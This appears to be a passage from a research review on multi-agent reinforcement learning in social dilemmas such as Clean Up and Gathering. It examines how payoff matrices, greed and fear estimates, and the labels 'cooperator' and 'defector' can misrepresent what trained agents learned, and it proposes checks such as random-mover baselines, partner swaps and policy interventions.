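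When two foragers meet, their payoffs lie between 1.87 and 1.99, and a plant is worth 2. Yasir and colleagues reason that these payoffs would be above 2 if the agents had not settled on the foraging equilibrium. They interpret payoffs below 2 as a sign that an agent only hurts itself when it tries something else.

An average just below 2 shows that the foragers sometimes did worse than eating a plant, most likely by walking into the stag alone and losing 1. If they never caught the stag together, an average of 1.87 means that this happened to an agent in about 4 per cent of episodes. These may have been accidents of movement that a different policy might have avoided, but the average doesn't show what would happen if one agent changed its policy.

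According to the matrices, if a forager switched to the trained hunting policy while its partner kept foraging, its payoff would fall from about 1.9 to about 0.5. Foraging is therefore an equilibrium of the restricted game with those two policies. The team's additional training adds little to this result, because both agents were learning at once, so neither faced a fixed partner. The same algorithm also failed to find joint hunting when it controlled both agents, so by Wright's standard its failure to find something better than foraging is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

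The rules provide a better argument, which needs no simulation. An agent can earn 25 only if both agents are on the stag's square. If its partner always goes to a plant and never touches the stag, the agent can earn at most 2, whatever its policy. Two perfect foragers are therefore in equilibrium in the full game. The trained foragers are close to perfect, but they may not be in exact equilibrium, because they occasionally touch the stag by mistake, and a partner that reached it at the same moment would earn 25.

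There is no such argument for the trained hunters. Joint hunting also looks like an equilibrium in their matrices, since a hunter that switched to foraging would earn about 2 instead of 8 to 15. But the maximum is 25, so the hunters must often have failed to catch the stag together. A new agent trained against one fixed hunter could well learn to time its approach better and earn more than the policy it replaced.

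## What can the labels get wrong about what the agents learned?

An accurate payoff matrix can still mislead readers about the agents behind it. Its averages show what a player would gain by switching from one kind of policy to another. The policies may not behave as their labels suggest, but readers tend to take the labels literally and picture a cooperator that holds back and a defector that takes advantage of it. Many of the ways to check this take little extra work, because researchers already have the policies and only need to play them in more situations or record more of what they do.

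### Restraint or lack of skill

Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering cooperators in games where apples were plentiful and a hit removed the rival only briefly, so these agents may never have learned to aim. The label "cooperator" covers both agents that could hit a rival but leave it alone and agents that would miss if they tried.

The two would behave differently if apples became scarce. The first could start shooting almost at once, while the second would need many episodes of practice. The difference could also affect the matrix, because a cooperator that shot back at a defector would get some time alone with the apples. That would raise S and reduce fear.

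Researchers can start by measuring how often agents fire the beam, both in the settings where they estimate the matrix and in those where the agents trained. Some of the shots may be random, because a Gathering agent still chose its action at random one step in ten by the end of training, and firing was one of its eight actions. If the random actions stay on during the test, an agent whose network never favours the beam will still fire about 1.25 times per hundred steps. A rate close to that suggests that the agent has not learned to fire, but it doesn't show whether the agent could hit anything.

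To find out how much cooperators already know about hitting rivals, researchers can train them further with scarce apples and long removals, and count the episodes until they do it regularly. Suppose a new agent takes 3,000 episodes and a cooperator takes 200 (the numbers are invented). The cooperator probably had most of the skill already. If it also took 3,000, it probably had little of it. The comparison is fair only if both agents follow the same schedule of random moves, because a new agent normally starts by moving entirely at random, which gives it many more chances to discover what the beam does.

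In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone, so a wolf may be labeled a defector only because it never learned to coordinate with a partner.

### Defection or incompetence

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a narrow corridor, where cooperating means standing aside to let a partner through. An agent that has never learned to stand aside will block the corridor and look like a defector, even if it gains nothing. A real case occurred in the mushroom game that Willis and colleagues tested, where the "defectors" ate red mushrooms although they would have earned more for themselves by eating green ones.

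One possible check is to replace the trained defectors with agents that move at random. If nothing changes, the defectors may not have learned to exploit anyone. Zhang and Zhao (2026) made such a replacement in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, and their results show how easily people could misread this check.

Their model has 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators pay a cost to produce a resource, and both types consume it. An agent never changes type. It learns only whether to stay, move left or move right, and its payoff rises with the resource on its patch and falls with the number of agents there. After training, Zhang and Zhao froze the policies and tested the cooperators with two sets of defectors, one that used its learned movements and one that moved at random. These are the averages over ten training runs:

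| Cooperators trained with | Defectors in the test | Total payoff of all agents | Resource level where cooperators stood | Resource level where defectors stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defectors | Random | 2,022 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Learning defectors | Learned | 1,977 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Random defectors | Random | 1,759 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Random defectors | Learned | 883 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the total payoff is 45 lower with learned defectors than with random ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −96 to 4, so the experiment found no clear effect on the total.

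The learned defectors, however, found much richer patches than the random ones, so they were less aimless. A unit of resource level is worth 6 to a defector and 7 to a cooperator. From the rounded averages, the defectors together gained about 220 from their better positions, while the cooperators lost about 250. The gain and the loss almost cancel out. Zhang and Zhao report that the combined benefit from the resource fell by only 38, but it fell in all ten runs.

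The same learned defectors did far more harm to cooperators that had trained with random ones, which a test with only one set of partners would not have shown. The total payoff fell by 876 (interval 600 to 1,180) as the loss from crowding roughly doubled.

The experiment can't show whether researchers have mistaken incompetence for defection, because the random movers, like the defectors they replaced, don't produce any resource. To use random movers as a check in a gridworld, researchers should compare them with trained defectors on their own returns and, separately, on their co-players' returns. If a trained defector earns no more among cooperators than a random mover would, it has not learned to exploit them.

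Random movement is also a weak baseline. An agent that eats red mushrooms would probably earn more than one that moves at random, but still miss the better policy of eating green ones. Researchers have to search for such a policy, as Willis and colleagues did when they trained agents alone and then added players one at a time.

In Zhang and Zhao's model, the label "cooperator" correctly describes what an agent produces but not how it moves, and the largest losses came from movement. The total payoff was about 2,199 when all the agents moved at random and 2,205 when only the defectors learned. When only the cooperators learned, it fell to 1,759 because they crowded onto the richest patches. They reached more of the resource, but their own average payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23.

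### Four kinds of defector in one game

The same label can also describe different behaviour in different studies. Four teams drew Schelling diagrams for versions of Clean Up, and each had its own kind of defector:

| Study | What makes an agent a defector | Does a defector clean? | What makes an agent a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | It has no cleaning action | Never | It can clean and receives a small group reward |
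| Willis and colleagues | It trained on its own reward | Usually, but it waits until the river is dirtier | It trained while sharing part of its reward |
| *SocialJax* | It trained on its own reward | No | It trained on common reward |
| Guo and colleagues | Its prompt tells it to care only about its own score | It may | Its prompt tells it to care about the whole group |

Willis and colleagues' defectors cleaned the river and *SocialJax*'s did not, although both were trained on individual reward. One likely reason is that Willis and colleagues' agents started from a policy that had learned the game alone, with pollution capped at 40 per cent, the level at which apples stop growing. Any cleaning then made some apples grow, so the policy could easily learn that cleaning leads to reward. Agents that start untrained, with a heavily polluted river, may clean many times before they see an apple.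 The same labelling rule can therefore produce different behaviour, depending on what the agents have already learned.

The kind of defector can also change the sign of fear. In an invented example, five defectors that cannot clean earn 0 each, while a lone cooperator among four of them earns 20, so fear is −20. If the defectors instead clean late, five of them earn 35 each, while a lone cooperator among four of them earns 30 because it starts first and does most of the cleaning. Fear is now 5, although the river and the cooperator are the same.

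Researchers can expose such differences by reporting how much each kind of agent cleaned at every point on the diagram and how dirty the river was at the start. Guo and colleagues could do this with very little extra work, since their software already records the effect of every shot an agent fires at waste. Researchers could also try several labelling rules in a single version of the game, which would separate the effect of the labels from the effects of different maps and game rules.

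### Policies that react to a partner

A policy may cooperate with one partner and defect against another. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1.

Two copying players cooperate throughout and each average 3 per round. Against a player that always defects, a copying player earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for an average of 0.9. The defector earns 4 once and 1 nine times, for an average of 1.3. If one player copies and the other always cooperates, both earn 3 per round.

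The matrix depends on which label the copying policy gets:

| Policy labelled cooperator | Policy labelled defector | R | S | T | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Copies | Always defects | 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| Always cooperates | Copies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No dilemma |

With copying players as the cooperators, greed is −1.7 and fear is 0.1. Nobody gains by defecting against a player that will soon defect in return. Researchers could easily arrive at the odd-looking labels in the last row if they classified policies by playing them against a defector. The copying policy would then defect in nine rounds out of ten and count as a defector.

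The cooperating set may also contain both agents that copy and agents that always cooperate. If a share q of them copy, a defector that meets one at random earns 4 − 2.7q on average, and greed is 1 − 2.7q. Greed therefore disappears once about 37 per cent of the cooperators copy, even though a defector could still exploit all the others.

Fear also depends on the length of the game. Over n rounds it averages 1/n per round, because the copying player loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. Over a thousand rounds, that is only 0.001. In a gridworld with noisy returns, researchers would struggle to distinguish such a small difference from zero, so whether they found any fear could depend on chance.

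The Stag Hunt result also depends on how crude the defector is. A player that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 3.1 on average against a copying player. The copying player has no chance to respond, so greed is positive again, at 0.1.

Guo and colleagues describe an episode of OpenCleanup in which an agent run by GPT-6-Sol planned to react to the others. It cleared no waste in the first two trials and ate 10 and then 15 apples. In its notes, it wrote that it would let the others clean while it harvested, but would check the river if apples stopped appearing. In the third trial, it could see no apples, and all four other agents were in the orchard. It set off for the river with a tool that worked on dark waste. Judged by the number of cells it had cleared, this agent was a defector, but it might well have cleaned in a group where nobody else did.

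To find policies that react to their partner, researchers can pair each policy with a partner that always cooperates and then with one that always defects, and report its behaviour in both cases. The copying policy cooperates in every round with the first partner and in only one round out of ten with the second. A single average of 55 per cent would make it look like a policy that cooperates about half the time with any partner. Researchers would do better to give such policies a third label and add them to the matrix as a separate choice.

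### Players with different incentives

An averaged matrix can also mislead when the players aren't in the same position. *Fairness over Equality* gives an example with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers:

| Prisoner | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No previous conviction | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
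| Previous conviction | −6 | −8 | −5 | −7 | 1 | 1 |

Both prisoners have the same incentive to defect, so averaging their payoffs gives the correct greed and fear. But comparing their sentences directly could easily lead someone to mistake the exploiter for the victim. When the prisoner with the conviction exploits the other, the exploiter gets five years and the victim gets only three.

The paper solves this by rescaling each player's payoffs between that player's worst and best results. Mutual cooperation is then worth 0.67 to both prisoners. This makes their behaviour easier to compare, but it removes any difference in how much is at stake, so a player with ten times as much to gain would get the same scores.

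The paper's definition of an unequal dilemma requires the four inequalities to hold for every player, so if there is greed, all the players are tempted, though perhaps by different amounts. Averages can mislead even more in games outside this definition, where only some players are tempted. Average greed can then be negative even though one player would gain by defecting, and one such player is enough to upset the equilibrium. Testing for an equilibrium therefore requires the largest gain available to any player, not the average.

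*Fairness over Equality* also reviews earlier work that found less cooperation in unequal dilemmas than in equal ones. Several studies found that disadvantaged players defect more often, but another found that players with high rewards were especially unlikely to cooperate. A single curve for the average player can't show either pattern.

Averaging over players can hide differences between agents that develop during training. Willis and colleagues had a good reason to average, because their agents had identical abilities and started in random places. But in their Clean Up recording, one of the seven agents cleaned full-time and would earn nothing without its share of the others' rewards, so it might have much more to gain by defecting than the agents that ate.

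Researchers can look for such differences by swapping the policies between positions and recording each return with the player's position and policy. If one position earns more whichever policy plays there, the map favours that position. If the advantage moves with the policy, the agents have learned different roles.

### Greed and fear are not motives

Researchers calculate greed and fear from average returns after training. A Gathering agent's network isn't given T or R, and nothing in its design requires it to calculate the difference between them.

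Leibo and colleagues say that their agents have no internal variables that correspond directly to factors psychologists have used to explain human cooperation, such as trust, emotion and concern for future consequences. But they also write of a "greed motivation" and a "fear motivation" in Gathering, and readers could easily take these phrases as descriptions of the agents.

To find out what drives an agent's behaviour, researchers can change part of its policy or part of what it sees. Zhang and Zhao did this with the cooperators that crowded together, summarising their learned choices as a simple rule. For example, on a poor patch with one richer neighbour, an agent moved towards the richer patch with probability 0.71 and away from it with probability 0.08. Agents that followed this rule clustered about as strongly as the original ones.

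Zhang and Zhao then made movement towards and away from the richer patch equally likely, without changing how often agents stayed put. The strong clusters disappeared in all 50 test runs. When they instead fixed the chance of staying at one third and kept the preference for richer patches, the clusters remained. So, at least under the simplified rule, the agents clustered because they moved towards richer patches, not because they were more likely to stay on them, which nobody could have learned from the payoffs alone.

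Each of these agents stored its policy in a table of 729 situations and three actions, which is much easier to edit than a neural network. In Gathering, researchers could instead change what the agent sees, for example by erasing the rival from its view for a few test episodes. If the agent fired just as often, its firing would not be a response to seeing a rival.

### What a two-way split is good for

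A two-way split is still a reasonable way to summarise a game. Cooperation comes in degrees, so researchers have to simplify it somehow, and each extra label adds many more mixtures to test. Five players can form 6 mixtures with two labels, 21 with three and 56 with four. Willis and colleagues played 225 episodes for each of the 8 mixtures in their seven-player games, or 1,800 episodes per game. A third label would have raised this to 36 mixtures and 8,100 episodes. It makes sense to begin with two labels and add another only when a check shows that it matters, as it would for a policy that copies its partner.

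Crude labels can be enough to reject an explanation. In Externality Mushrooms, an agent generally earned more by switching to the policy that ate more green mushrooms, so a conflict between the two policies could not explain why the agents kept eating red ones. "Defector" was a poor description of the red-eaters, but this conclusion still holds because it depends only on the rewards each kind of policy earned.

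A finding is also more convincing when studies that label agents differently agree on it. Hughes and colleagues, *SocialJax* and Guo and colleagues all found greed in versions of Clean Up. The defectors in one study could not clean, those in another had learned not to, and those in the third were only prompted to be selfish. A mistake in one of these labels could not easily explain the same result in all three studies. The amount of greed is harder to compare, because each study measured the gain from a different change in behaviour.
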